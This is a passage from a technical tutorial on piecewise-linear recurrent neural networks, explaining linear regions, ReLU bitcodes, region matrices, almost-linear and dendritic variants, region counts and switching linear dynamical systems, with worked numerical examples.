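# Piecewise-linear recurrent networks: reading nonlinear dynamics from linear regions, bitcodes and region matrices

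## Why are linear dynamics easier to read than nonlinear ones?

A piecewise-linear recurrent neural network (PLRNN) is a recurrent network whose state space is divided into regions, each with its own linear update rule. Standard matrix algebra can analyse the rule in each region exactly. Researchers fit PLRNNs to time series, often recordings of brain activity, and also train them on tasks to find out how a network performs them.

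### A map applied over and over

A recurrent network has a latent state $z$, which is a list of $M$ numbers. At each time step, it computes a new state $z_t = F(z_{t-1}, s_t)$ from the previous state and the current input $s_t$. If the input is absent or constant, the network applies the same map at every step and is a dynamical system in discrete time. The successive states form a trajectory through an $M$-dimensional state space.

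Most questions about such a system concern where its trajectories end up. A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged, $z^* = F(z^*)$. A $k$-cycle is a set of $k$ different states that the network repeatedly visits in the same order. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which trajectories from all around converge, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead there. Not every fixed point is an attractor. For example, a pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point, but a small push makes it fall. A system with more than one attractor is multistable. Neuroscientists have long proposed multistability as a mechanism for short-term memory, since a brief input can push the state into another basin, where it then stays. A chaotic trajectory remains within bounds but never settles into a repeating pattern, and two trajectories that start almost together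 separate exponentially fast. *Generative learning for nonlinear dynamics* (Gilpin, 2023) relates the rates of separation to the amount of new information the system produces.

The Jacobian of $F$ is the $M \times M$ matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which the next value of unit $i$ changes with the present value of unit $j$. The Jacobian is the same at every state if $F$ is linear, but varies from state to state if $F$ is nonlinear.

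### What eigenvalues reveal

A single unit with the update $z_t = a z_{t-1} + h$ has exactly one fixed point, $z^* = h/(1-a)$, unless $a = 1$. (The constant $h$ makes this map strictly affine, but the literature mostly calls such maps linear too.) Each step multiplies the displacement from the fixed point by $a$, so after $t$ steps it is $a^t$ times its initial value. With $a = 0.5$ the displacement halves at each step. With $a = 1.1$ it doubles about every seven steps and grows without bound. A negative $a$ makes the state alternate between the two sides of the fixed point. For memory, the interesting values of $a$ are just below 1. At $a = 0.99$ a disturbance takes 69 steps to lose half its size, so the unit holds a trace of an input long after it ends. With $a = 1$ and $h = 0$, the unit keeps any value forever.

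With two units the number $a$ becomes a matrix, for instance

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's eigenvectors and eigenvalues are more useful than its entries for understanding the dynamics. Eigenvectors are the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. Here the direction $(1, 1)$ has eigenvalue 0.99 and the direction $(1, -1)$ has eigenvalue 0.51. If the network starts at $(1, 0)$, ten steps later it is at about $(0.45, 0.45)$. The sum of the two units has hardly decayed, which makes $(1, 1)$ a slow mode, while their difference has almost vanished. The network therefore still holds the total activity but not which unit had it.

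Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, and then the state rotates. A matrix that turns the plane by 30 degrees and scales it by 0.95 has a pair of eigenvalues with absolute value 0.95 and angles of plus and minus 30 degrees. Its trajectories spiral inwards, completing a turn every twelve steps and losing a little under half their radius each turn.

The same analysis applies to a hundred units, except that some matrices lack a full set of eigenvectors and need an extra term. Each eigenvalue's absolute value determines whether its mode decays (below 1) or grows (above 1), and its angle sets the period of any oscillation. If some eigenvalues have absolute values below 1 and others above 1, the fixed point is a saddle, which trajectories approach along some directions and leave along others. Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling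 Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, describe how slow modes can accumulate evidence or retain a graded value, and how oscillating modes can carry rhythm.

### What a linear system cannot do

Linear maps are easy to read, but they can produce only a few kinds of behaviour. If a linear map had two fixed points, every point on the straight line through them would also be fixed, so it can't have two separate attracting points. If it had a cycle, the average of the cycle's states would be a fixed point, and enlarging or shrinking the cycle around that point would give another cycle. No cycle can therefore be isolated and attract nearby trajectories. Bounded chaos is also impossible, because the gap between two trajectories follows the same linear rule wherever they are and however large the gap is. If the gap grows exponentially, it keeps growing, and at least one of the trajectories leaves every bounded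 region.

Durstewitz (2017), in *A state space approach for piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks*, points out that a linear model cannot be used to test whether an animal holds a memory by multistability or by slow decay, because it has at most one isolated fixed point or else a neutral continuum of them. A linear network also cannot gate inputs (let an input through in one context and block it in another), because a given input shifts the state by the same amount whatever the state was before.

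### Linearising a smooth network point by point

Most trained recurrent networks use smooth nonlinear units, such as the S-shaped tanh function. The usual way of reading them goes back to Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, and its idea is to look for places where the nonlinear network behaves almost linearly. They defined a function that measures how fast the state is moving, which for a discrete-time network amounts to

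$$q(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(z) - z \rVert^2 .$$

At a fixed point, $q$ is zero. To find such points, the analyst runs the network on its task and uses an optimiser to minimise $q$, starting from states taken from the resulting trajectories. Wherever the optimiser converges with $q$ at or near zero, the analyst computes the Jacobian $J$ and treats a small deviation $\delta$ from that point as following the linear rule $\delta_t = J\,\delta_{t-1}$. The eigenvalues of $J$ then have the meanings given above. Points where $q$ is small but not zero, which Sussillo and Barak call slow points, can also be used if the linear term is larger than both the remaining motion at the point and the effect of curvature around it.

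Their best-known example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits, each of which a brief pulse can set to +1 or −1. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. As the researchers gradually increased the size of a pulse, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle until the network switched to the new memory, which is good evidence that it switches by way of the saddles. The remaining two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious role in the task.

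This reading of a trained network is about as clean as one could hope for, but it is only guaranteed near the fixed point. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, on which the method rests, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation in some neighbourhood of a hyperbolic fixed point, one with no eigenvalue of absolute value exactly 1. The theorem does not give the size of that neighbourhood. It also excludes fixed points with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which a perfect memory would have. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) acknowledges this gap but reports that it has not caused much difficulty in practice. The linear approximation sometimes holds surprisingly far from the fixed points, though this has to be checked for each network. In a network that generated sine waves at 51 frequencies, Sussillo and Barak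 found that the linear term was at least twice the quadratic one along every trajectory, even though the trajectories went far from the fixed points.

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*. A region in which one linearisation holds cannot contain two isolated fixed points, a cycle or a chaotic attractor, so the linearisations alone never show how such objects fit together. They reject linearisation around slow points altogether, and they also object that the analyst chooses how slow a point must be to count, a cut-off that Sussillo and Barak themselves call arbitrary. They propose fitting a low-dimensional curved surface that attracts the trajectories. They tried this on a 100-unit decision network that earlier work had explained by a "line attractor", a curve of slow points along which evidence accumulates.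 With the sensory input off, they found a single stable fixed point with a slow curve leading into it. With the input on, they found two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable one between them whose position determined which choice the network made. The slow points did exist, but they were only part of the mechanism.

The search can also miss fixed points, because $q$ has many separate valleys and each descent ends in the one it started above. The number of starting points varies widely between papers. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a search from 10,000 visited states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starts for each of two rhythms: the average state during the rhythm and five slightly perturbed copies of it. Six starts may well be enough to find a fixed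 point close to a given rhythm, but they can't rule out others. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, aimed for a global solution by following certain curves through state space. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), count this among the numerical methods that scale badly with the number of units, give only approximate answers, and were not designed to find cycles.

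### Networks that are linear in pieces

Sussillo and Barak had already tried something close to a piecewise-linear network. They took a network that computed a running average of its last two inputs and replaced its nonlinear rule with a set of linear ones, applying at each moment the rule for the nearest of 2,000 slow points. This reproduced the network's transitions fairly well, but each linear rule was an approximation, and the borders between regions depended on which slow points the search had found.

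A network of ReLU units needs no such approximation. A ReLU passes positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero, so the whole update is a single affine map within each region of states where the same units are on. The Jacobian is constant there, and its eigenvalues describe the motion exactly, even far from any fixed point, until the trajectory enters another region.

A map with a single kink can behave in ways that a linear map cannot. Consider the map on the interval from 0 to 1 that doubles $z$ when $z$ is at most ½ and otherwise returns $2 - 2z$. Each step doubles the distance between two states on the same side of the kink, as an unstable linear rule would, but the downward slope folds them back into the interval. This is the tent map, a textbook example of chaos. Marraffa and colleagues group piecewise-linear models with linear ones and say that the resulting descriptions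 cannot capture coexisting attractors or chaos. That is true of each linear piece, but not of the whole model. For example, Durstewitz gives a piecewise-linear network of five units with three stable states.

Piecewise-linear modelling is much older than its use in machine learning. Coombes, Şaylı and colleagues (2023), in *Oscillatory networks*, trace it through electrical and mechanical engineering and into neuroscience, where the McKean model of the nerve impulse replaces a cubic curve in an earlier model with straight segments of roughly the same shape. One can then solve the equations in each zone and join the solutions at the borders. This gives explicit expressions for oscillations, which the smooth model does not, but many standard theorems about smooth systems no longer apply. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, list among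 the close relatives of the PLRNN threshold-linear networks, which model interacting neurons that respond in proportion to their input once it passes a threshold.

The PLRNN in its present role dates from Durstewitz's 2017 paper. Durstewitz placed a small ReLU network inside a state-space model, a statistical model in which unobserved latent states evolve by one equation and produce noisy measurements by another, and fitted it to recordings of 19 neurons from the frontal cortex of rats. The rats had to alternate between two levers, so they had to remember their last choice through a delay of at least ten seconds. Of 400 fits from different starting values, only 2.5% had several stable states. In most fits, the largest eigenvalue at the fixed points had moved close to 1, which suggests that the model bridged the delay through slow decay. Durstewitz used only one small data set and presented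 the result more as an illustration of the method than as a finding about memory.

When the latent states could adjust to the recordings, a purely linear model fitted them as well as the PLRNN did, and even better with more than five latent units, probably by overfitting. When both models had to forecast without seeing the data, the linear model did worse, and the gap widened the further ahead they forecast. A close fit to a recording is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured the dynamics.

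### Modelling a system, or explaining a network

That last point lies behind one of the two main uses of these networks, dynamical systems reconstruction. The researcher has time series from a system with unknown equations and wants a model that, when it runs freely, has the same attractors and the same kind of long-term motion as the system. Matching the recorded series point by point is a poor test of this, because chaotic trajectories separate so fast that even a perfect model will soon disagree with the data if it starts from a slightly different state. Koppe, Toutounji and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems via generative recurrent neural networks*, show two PLRNNs fitted to the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of atmospheric convection. One reproduced the chaotic attractor well and had a mean squared error of 2.48, while the other had collapsed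 into a simple repeating loop but had a lower error of 1.4. Koppe and colleagues therefore compare how often the model and the system visit each part of state space.

The other use starts from a task. A researcher trains a network to classify sequences, say, or to remember a cue, and then asks how it does so. The aim is to explain the network itself, so there is no outside system for it to resemble. Brenner and Koppe take this approach with the almost-linear recurrent network (AL-RNN), a PLRNN in which only some units are ReLUs. The AL-RNN was first a tool for reconstruction, and they train it on tasks to see how much nonlinearity each task requires.

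## How do ReLU units divide the state space into linear regions?

The update rule of a PLRNN is that of a linear network with one extra term:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W \max(0, z_{t-1}) + C s_t + h .$$

The maximum acts on each of the $M$ entries of $z_{t-1}$ separately. $A$ is a diagonal matrix, so it links each unit only to its own previous value. $W$ holds the connections that run through the ReLUs. Its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the weight with which unit $j$ drives unit $i$ when unit $j$ is positive. Some versions keep the diagonal of $W$ at zero, but here a unit may also act on itself through its ReLU. $C$ weights the external input $s_t$, and $h$ is a constant vector. A unit below zero stops driving the others, but $A$ still carries its value to the next step.

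### Replacing the ReLU with zeros and ones

A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise. So let $d_m = 1$ if $z_m > 0$ and $d_m = 0$ if not, and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. Then $\max(0, z) = Dz$, and the update becomes

$$z_t = (A + W D)\, z_{t-1} + C s_t + h .$$

*Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to expose the PLRNN's linear pieces. The form is exact. The nonlinearity is now in $D$, which depends only on the signs of the state's entries. All states with the same signs share the same $D$ and therefore the same region matrix $A + WD$. The string $d_1 d_2 \dots d_M$ is the bitcode of that region.

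For two units the region matrix is

$$A + WD = \begin{pmatrix} a_1 + d_1 w_{11} & d_2 w_{12} \\ d_1 w_{21} & a_2 + d_2 w_{22} \end{pmatrix},$$

and the bitcodes 00, 01, 10 and 11 name the four quadrants of the plane. The switching boundaries are the two axes. With $M$ units there are $2^M$ sign patterns and as many regions, so a network of 20 units has 1,048,576 of them.

Only 420 numbers (20 in $A$ and 400 in $W$) determine all of those matrices. The region matrix is $A$ when every unit is off and $A + W$ when every unit is on. Any other region matrix takes each column from one of these two, depending on whether that column's unit is off or on. Training that changes the dynamics in one region therefore changes them in many others too. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, note a similar dependence between the linear pieces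 of deep networks and consider it an advantage, because a network that could set every piece independently would badly overfit its data.

### A network with one unit

The smallest example has a single unit with $A = 1.5$, $W = -3$, $h = 1$ and no input. Below zero the ReLU contributes nothing and the slope is 1.5. Above zero the slope is $1.5 - 3 = -1.5$:

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 1.5\, z_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } z_{t-1} \le 0 \quad (\text{bit } 0) \\ -1.5\, z_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } z_{t-1} > 0 \quad (\text{bit } 1) \end{cases}$$

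The graph is a tent with its peak at $z = 0$, a flatter relative of the tent map. From $z = 1$ the unit goes through these states:

| Step | State | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.90625 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.359 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.461 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 1 |

A state between −0.5 and 1 always leads to another state in that interval. As in the tent map, each step increases the distance between two states on the same side of zero, here by a factor of 1.5, but states on opposite sides can lead to the same state. For example, −0.3 and 0.3 both lead to 0.55.

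### What changes at a boundary

Suppose that a state moves across the boundary $z_j = 0$ and every other unit keeps its sign. Only bit $j$ flips. In the product $WD$, bit $j$ multiplies column $j$ of $W$, so the two region matrices differ in column $j$ and nowhere else. Call that column $w_j$. For a state with $j$-th entry $z_j$, the two rules give results that differ by

$$w_j z_j .$$

At the boundary, $z_j$ is zero, so the two rules give the same value there, however large the weights in $w_j$ are. The map is therefore continuous, although its slope jumps. In the one-unit example, the slopes are 1.5 and −1.5, and both lines equal 1 at $z = 0$.

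A state exactly on a boundary belongs to neither side, and Brenner and colleagues set such states aside because their coding is ambiguous. The convention above gives them the bit 0, but the bit 1 would lead to the same next state.

Neighbouring regions, which share a stretch of boundary, differ in one bit. Because time is discrete, the state can cross several boundaries in a single step, for instance going straight from 00 to 11. Each step uses the region matrix of the region where it begins.

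### Almost-linear networks: more units without more regions

Each additional ReLU unit doubles the number of regions, and a PLRNN often needs many units, typically at least as many as there are observed variables. The AL-RNN separates the two numbers. It applies the ReLU to only the last $P$ of its $M$ units and leaves the others linear:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W \Phi^*(z_{t-1}) + C s_t + h, \qquad \Phi^*(z) = \big(z_1, \dots, z_{M-P},\, \max(0, z_{M-P+1}), \dots, \max(0, z_M)\big).$$

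A linear unit behaves like a ReLU unit whose bit is always 1. The matrix $D$ therefore has $M - P$ permanent ones on its diagonal, and the bitcode needs only the other $P$ entries. There are at most $2^P$ region matrices, whatever the value of $M$. Brenner and Koppe illustrate this with a network of four linear and two ReLU units, which has four regions instead of the 64 that six ReLU units would make.

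The linear units add dimensions to the state space but no boundaries, so each region is unbounded along every linear direction. Brenner and colleagues want the extra dimensions to represent unrecorded variables of the system and to separate trajectories that would cross in a smaller space. For a linear unit, the diagonal entries of $A$ and $W$ have the same effect. Brenner and Koppe set the entry in $A$ to zero to avoid the duplication, while the 2024 paper keeps both entries and reports that the duplication makes little difference.

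Brenner and Koppe also try other functions in place of the ReLU, including tanh and GELU, which are smooth. A network with a smooth function still has a controllable number of nonlinear units, but it has no linear regions, and its bits record only the signs of those units.

### Dendritic and shallow networks: more regions in fewer dimensions

Other designs aim to fit a system with as few latent dimensions as possible, and they accept more regions in return. The dendritic PLRNN is due to Brenner, Hess and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Its name comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs and which can have thresholds of their own. Each unit gets $B$ thresholds instead of one:

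$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W \sum_{b=1}^{B} \alpha_b \max(0, z_{t-1} - h_b) + C s_t + h_0 .$$

The $\alpha_b$ are slopes, and the vector $h_b$ holds the $b$-th threshold of every unit. Each unit now acts on the others through a piecewise-linear function with $B$ kinks. The boundaries, at $z_m = h_{m,b}$, are still perpendicular to the axes but no longer all pass through the origin. They divide each axis into $B + 1$ intervals and the state space into a grid of $(B+1)^M$ regions.

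Two units with two thresholds each divide their state space into a three-by-three grid of nine regions. Their four ReLUs could form 16 bitcodes, but seven never occur because a unit above its higher threshold is also above its lower one. The number of regions grows quickly with more units and thresholds. For the three-variable Lorenz system, Brenner and colleagues used 22 units with 20 thresholds each, which gives $21^{22}$ regions, or about $10^{29}$.

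The shallow PLRNN of Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, puts its ReLUs in a separate hidden layer of $L$ units, usually with $L$ greater than $M$:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W_1 \max(0, W_2 z_{t-1} + h_2) + h_1 .$$

Here $W_2$ turns the $M$ latent values into $L$ inputs for the ReLUs, and $W_1$ feeds their outputs back. Each hidden unit switches where its input is zero. The points where this happens form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension less than the space around it (a line in a plane, a plane in ordinary space). This is the only design in which the hyperplanes can lie at any angle and any distance from the origin. A dendritic PLRNN is the special case with $L = MB$ in which each row of $W_2$ picks out a single latent value.

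The region matrix becomes $A + W_1 D W_2$, where $D$ now has $L$ bits on its diagonal. The constant term, $W_1 D h_2 + h_1$, also depends on the region. When hidden unit $l$ switches on, the region matrix changes by column $l$ of $W_1$ times row $l$ of $W_2$, which can alter every column. The map is still continuous because the input to the switching ReLU is zero at the boundary.

Hess and colleagues used a shallow network with 16 latent dimensions to reconstruct a 64-channel recording of electrical activity on the scalp, whereas the dendritic PLRNN used 105. It is unclear how much of this reduction comes from the freely placed boundaries, because they also introduced a new training method. When the shallow network was trained on the same recording with an earlier method, the median mismatch between the shapes of the true and reconstructed attractors was 14 instead of 2.1.

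### How many regions can hyperplanes make?

Hess and colleagues write that finding the largest possible stretching of their network would require evaluating $2^L$ regions, which is the number of bitcodes. When $L$ is greater than $M$, there are fewer regions than bitcodes, because many bitcodes correspond to no point in the state space.

Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, although three bits have eight combinations. One line makes two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. If a third line meets the other two at different points, they cut it into three pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two, which brings the total to seven. If all three lines meet at one point, there are only six regions. Pascanu and colleagues use this argument for any number of lines to show that a line added to $m$ others creates at most $m + 1$ new regions, so the maximum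 totals, starting from zero lines, are 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on.

The general rule is a result from geometry known as Zaslavsky's theorem. In $M$ dimensions, $n$ hyperplanes make at most

$$\sum_{r=0}^{M} \binom{n}{r}$$

regions, where $\binom{n}{r}$ is the number of ways to choose $r$ of the $n$ hyperplanes. They reach this maximum when they are in general position, which excludes coincidences such as parallel hyperplanes or three lines through one point. Trained weights are very unlikely to produce such coincidences unless the design forces them.

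If $n$ is at most $M$, the sum equals $2^n$ and every bitcode has a region. This covers the standard PLRNN, with $M$ boundaries in $M$ dimensions, and the AL-RNN, with $P$ boundaries in $M$ dimensions. If $n$ is much greater than $M$, the sum grows only like $n^M$. A shallow PLRNN with three latent dimensions and 50 hidden ReLUs has about $10^{15}$ bitcodes but at most 20,876 regions.

A network with many ReLU units has far fewer regions to analyze if its weight matrix has low rank. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose $N \times N$ weight matrix is the product of an $N \times R$ and an $R \times N$ matrix, with $R$ small. Without noise, activity outside a certain $R$-dimensional subspace decays, so the long-term dynamics can visit only the regions that this subspace intersects. For example,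 two units divide the plane into four regions, but a typical line through the plane crosses only three. With 100 units and $R = 2$, the subspace intersects regions with at most 5,051 of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible bitcodes. These networks run in continuous time, but that doesn't affect the count.

A ReLU has no upper limit, so the state can grow without bound. Many networks in use guard against this with clipped units, which subtract a second ReLU with a different threshold so that the output levels off. Hess and colleagues use them, as do Pals and colleagues in their fits to recorded data. Each clipped unit has two parallel boundaries instead of one. Pals and colleagues prove that $n$ families of $k$ parallel hyperplanes make at most $\sum_r k^r \binom{n}{r}$ regions. For 50 units in three dimensions, clipping raises this maximum from 20,876 to 161,801.

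All these figures are upper limits on the regions that exist. A trajectory may visit only a few of them.

### Where the input enters

In the PLRNN and the AL-RNN, the input term $C s_t$ is outside the ReLU. It adds a vector to the next state but does not affect $D$, which depends only on the previous state, so the region boundaries and matrices stay the same. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) accordingly gives the Jacobian of the PLRNN as the region matrix, with no input term. An input can still change the dynamics by moving the state into another region, whose matrix then applies at the following step.

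A standard ReLU network puts the input inside:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_t + U x_t).$$

Here $h$ is the state and $x$ the input. Unit $i$ now switches where the $i$-th entry of $W h_t + U x_t$ is zero, so changing the input shifts that boundary parallel to itself in state space. For example, a single unit with $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\, h_t + x_t)$ and $h_t = 1$ is on without input, and the slope is 0.9. An input of −2 moves the boundary to about 2.2, so the unit is off and the slope is 0. The same state therefore follows a different linear rule when the input changes. The region matrix of such a network is $DW$, in which zero bits erase rows of $W$ instead of columns.

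The difference is partly one of bookkeeping. Let $v_t$ be the vector that enters the ReLUs, so that $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_t)$. Then

$$v_{t+1} = W\, \mathrm{ReLU}(v_t) + U x_t ,$$

which is a PLRNN with $A = 0$. In terms of $v$ the boundaries are back at zero and the input is additive. Anyone who assigns bitcodes to a standard ReLU network therefore has to say which vector counts as the state, because the regions of $h$ move with the input and those of $v$ do not.

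### Different bitcodes, same map

A bitcode records which ReLUs are on, but some of its bits may not affect the dynamics. If column $j$ of $W$ contains only zeros, the output of unit $j$'s ReLU doesn't reach any unit, so flipping bit $j$ doesn't change the region matrix. For example, a two-unit PLRNN in which only the first column of $W$ has nonzero entries has four bitcodes but only two maps. In a standard PLRNN, two bitcodes can share a map only in this way, because column $j$ of the region matrix depends only on bit $j$.

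Hidden layers allow subtler cases. Consider three hidden ReLUs that together contribute

$$\max(0, z) - 2\max(0, z - 1) + \max(0, z - 2).$$

This sum is zero for $z$ below 0, rises to 1 at $z = 1$, falls back to zero at $z = 2$ and stays there. The regions with bitcodes 000 and 111 are at opposite ends of the line but have the same map, while the two regions between them have maps that differ from it and from each other.

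The same problem arises in feedforward networks, where adjacent regions can compute the same function if, for example, a whole layer is off in both. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) describes a method that recovers a network's weights from the positions of its boundaries. The method cannot detect a boundary where the function stays the same, so it requires every boundary to separate two different functions. Adjacent regions that compute exactly the same function are probably rare in trained networks. A column $w_j$ of very small weights is much more likely, and the dynamics then barely change when bit $j$ flips, so the size of $w_j$ is worth checking before reading much into that bit.

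### Same eigenvalues, different maps

The opposite mistake is to treat two regions as equivalent because their eigenvalues agree. Take an AL-RNN with one linear unit and one ReLU unit, no constant term, and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unit 1 keeps its own value and adds half of unit 2 whenever unit 2 is positive. Unit 2 shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. The bitcode has a single bit, that of unit 2, and the region matrices are

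$$\text{bit } 0: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{bit } 1: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both region matrices have eigenvalues 1 and 0.2. Each region therefore has one direction along which a value persists indefinitely and one along which it decays quickly, so the eigenvalues alone don't distinguish the two regions.

From $(0, 4)$ the network goes to $(2, 0.8)$, then $(2.4, 0.16)$, then $(2.48, 0.032)$, and it approaches $(2.5, 0)$. From $(0, -4)$ it goes to $(0, -0.8)$, then $(0, -0.16)$, and it approaches $(0, 0)$. Only the positive starting value changes unit 1 permanently. A linear network could not do this, because if it took $(0, 4)$ to $(2.5, 0)$, it would have to take $(0, -4)$ to $(-2.5, 0)$.

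The difference comes from the eigenvectors. In both regions, the direction $(1, 0)$ has eigenvalue 1. When the bit is 0, the fading direction is $(0, 1)$, so a value in unit 2 fades completely. When the bit is 1, the fading direction is $(-0.625, 1)$, so the state $(0, 4)$ is the sum of $4 \times (-0.625, 1)$, which fades, and $2.5 \times (1, 0)$, which stays.

The ReLU unit works as a gate, and a sufficiently negative past value can keep it closed when an input arrives. Suppose an input pulse adds 4 to unit 2. If unit 2 starts at 0, it rises to 4, and unit 1 eventually gains 2.5. If unit 2 starts at −25, it moves to $0.2 \times (-25) + 4 = -1$, so its bit stays 0 and unit 1 gains nothing.

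## How does a switching linear dynamical system choose its rule?

In a PLRNN, the signs of the latent values determine which matrix applies. A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) also follows one of several linear rules at each step, but a separate variable determines which one. The idea goes back to control engineering around 1970, and neuroscientists now use models based on it for much the same purpose as PLRNNs.

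### A switch that ignores the state

An SLDS has two latent states. The continuous state $z_t$ is a list of $M$ numbers, as before. The discrete state $k_t$ is a whole number from 1 to $K$ that names the rule in force. In the plain version, $k_t$ follows a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities of its next value depend only on its present value. The chosen rule updates the continuous state, and a linear readout turns the result into observations $y_t$:

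$$z_t = A_{k_t} z_{t-1} + b_{k_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = C z_t + d + \eta_t .$$

Each rule has its own matrix $A_k$, offset $b_k$ and covariance for the Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_t$. The term $\eta_t$ is measurement noise. Because the readout is linear, the noise-free activity the model predicts for a large population of neurons lies in a flat subspace with at most $M$ dimensions. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) object in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* that recorded activity does not look like this. The same objection applies to a PLRNN with a linear readout.

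The plain SLDS has $K$ linear rules but no linear regions, because its Markov chain does not depend on $z$ and any of the rules can apply to the same continuous state. In the one-unit network of the previous section, the rules $1.5z + 1$ and $-1.5z + 1$ keep the state between −0.5 and 1 as long as the first applies below zero and the second above. If a Markov chain chooses the rule instead, the state can go from 1 to 2.5 rather than to −0.5. Once the state is more than 2 away from zero, both rules move it further from zero at every step, so it never returns.

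Timing is also a problem, because no fixed probability of continuing makes a rule last about 100 steps every time. If a rule continues with probability 0.99 at each step, it lasts 100 steps on average, but its most likely duration is one step.

The input can also determine the rule. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) introduces a network in which each input selects a matrix and an offset, and this switching is the only nonlinearity. If the input is constant, the network applies the same affine map at every step and has all the limits of linear systems.

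### Letting the state choose

Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, make the choice of the next rule depend on the continuous state. Their recurrent SLDS first computes $K - 1$ numbers,

$$\nu = R_{k_{t-1}} z_{t-1} + r_{k_{t-1}} ,$$

and then converts them into $K$ probabilities by a procedure known as stick-breaking:

$$p(k_t = k) = \sigma(\nu_k) \prod_{j<k} \big(1 - \sigma(\nu_j)\big) \quad \text{for } k < K .$$

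The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Rule 1 gets the fraction $\sigma(\nu_1)$ of the total probability, rule 2 gets the fraction $\sigma(\nu_2)$ of what is left, and so on. The last rule gets the remainder. With three rules and $\nu = (0, 2)$, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06.

Each $\nu_j$ changes sign on a hyperplane, which can lie at any angle and any distance from the origin. The first hyperplane separates rule 1 from all the others, and the second divides only the side not assigned to rule 1. In this way, $K - 1$ hyperplanes make $K$ regions. In a PLRNN, by contrast, every boundary runs through the whole state space. The switching model's boundaries are also soft, because $\sigma(\nu_j)$ is ½ on the hyperplane and gradually approaches 0 or 1 on either side, faster when the weights in $R$ are larger.

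This gives one partition for each current rule, because $R$ and $r$ carry the subscript $k_{t-1}$. Linderman and colleagues also define a version that shares $R$ but keeps a separate $r$ for each rule, so the hyperplanes shift when the rule changes. A thermostat that starts the heating at 19 degrees and stops it at 21 works this way. At 20 degrees, the heating stays on or off, whichever it already was. Only their "recurrence-only" version, which shares both $R$ and $r$, has a single partition of the state space, as a PLRNN does.

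Linderman and colleagues simulated a system whose four rules carry a two-dimensional state around an oval track. Both kinds of SLDS could infer which rule was active at each time, but when the models ran freely, only the recurrent SLDS went round the track regularly. On data from the Lorenz system, the recurrent SLDS learned two rules, one for each lobe of the attractor, with a plane as the boundary between them. The plain SLDS switched rules independently of position, and its trajectories went far from the origin.

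Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*. They trained models on 10,000 short videos of a ball bouncing in a box, with four rules for the four diagonal directions of motion. They scored how well each model identified the current direction, with 1 as a perfect score. When switching did not depend on the state, their model scored 0.87 on frames it could see and 0.36 on its own predictions for the next 36 frames. With state-dependent switching, it scored 1.00 and 0.93. An older model with state-dependent switching and a different training method scored nearly as well, at 0.998 and 0.91, so most of the gain probably comes from the state-dependent switching.

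### Fitting a recurrent SLDS

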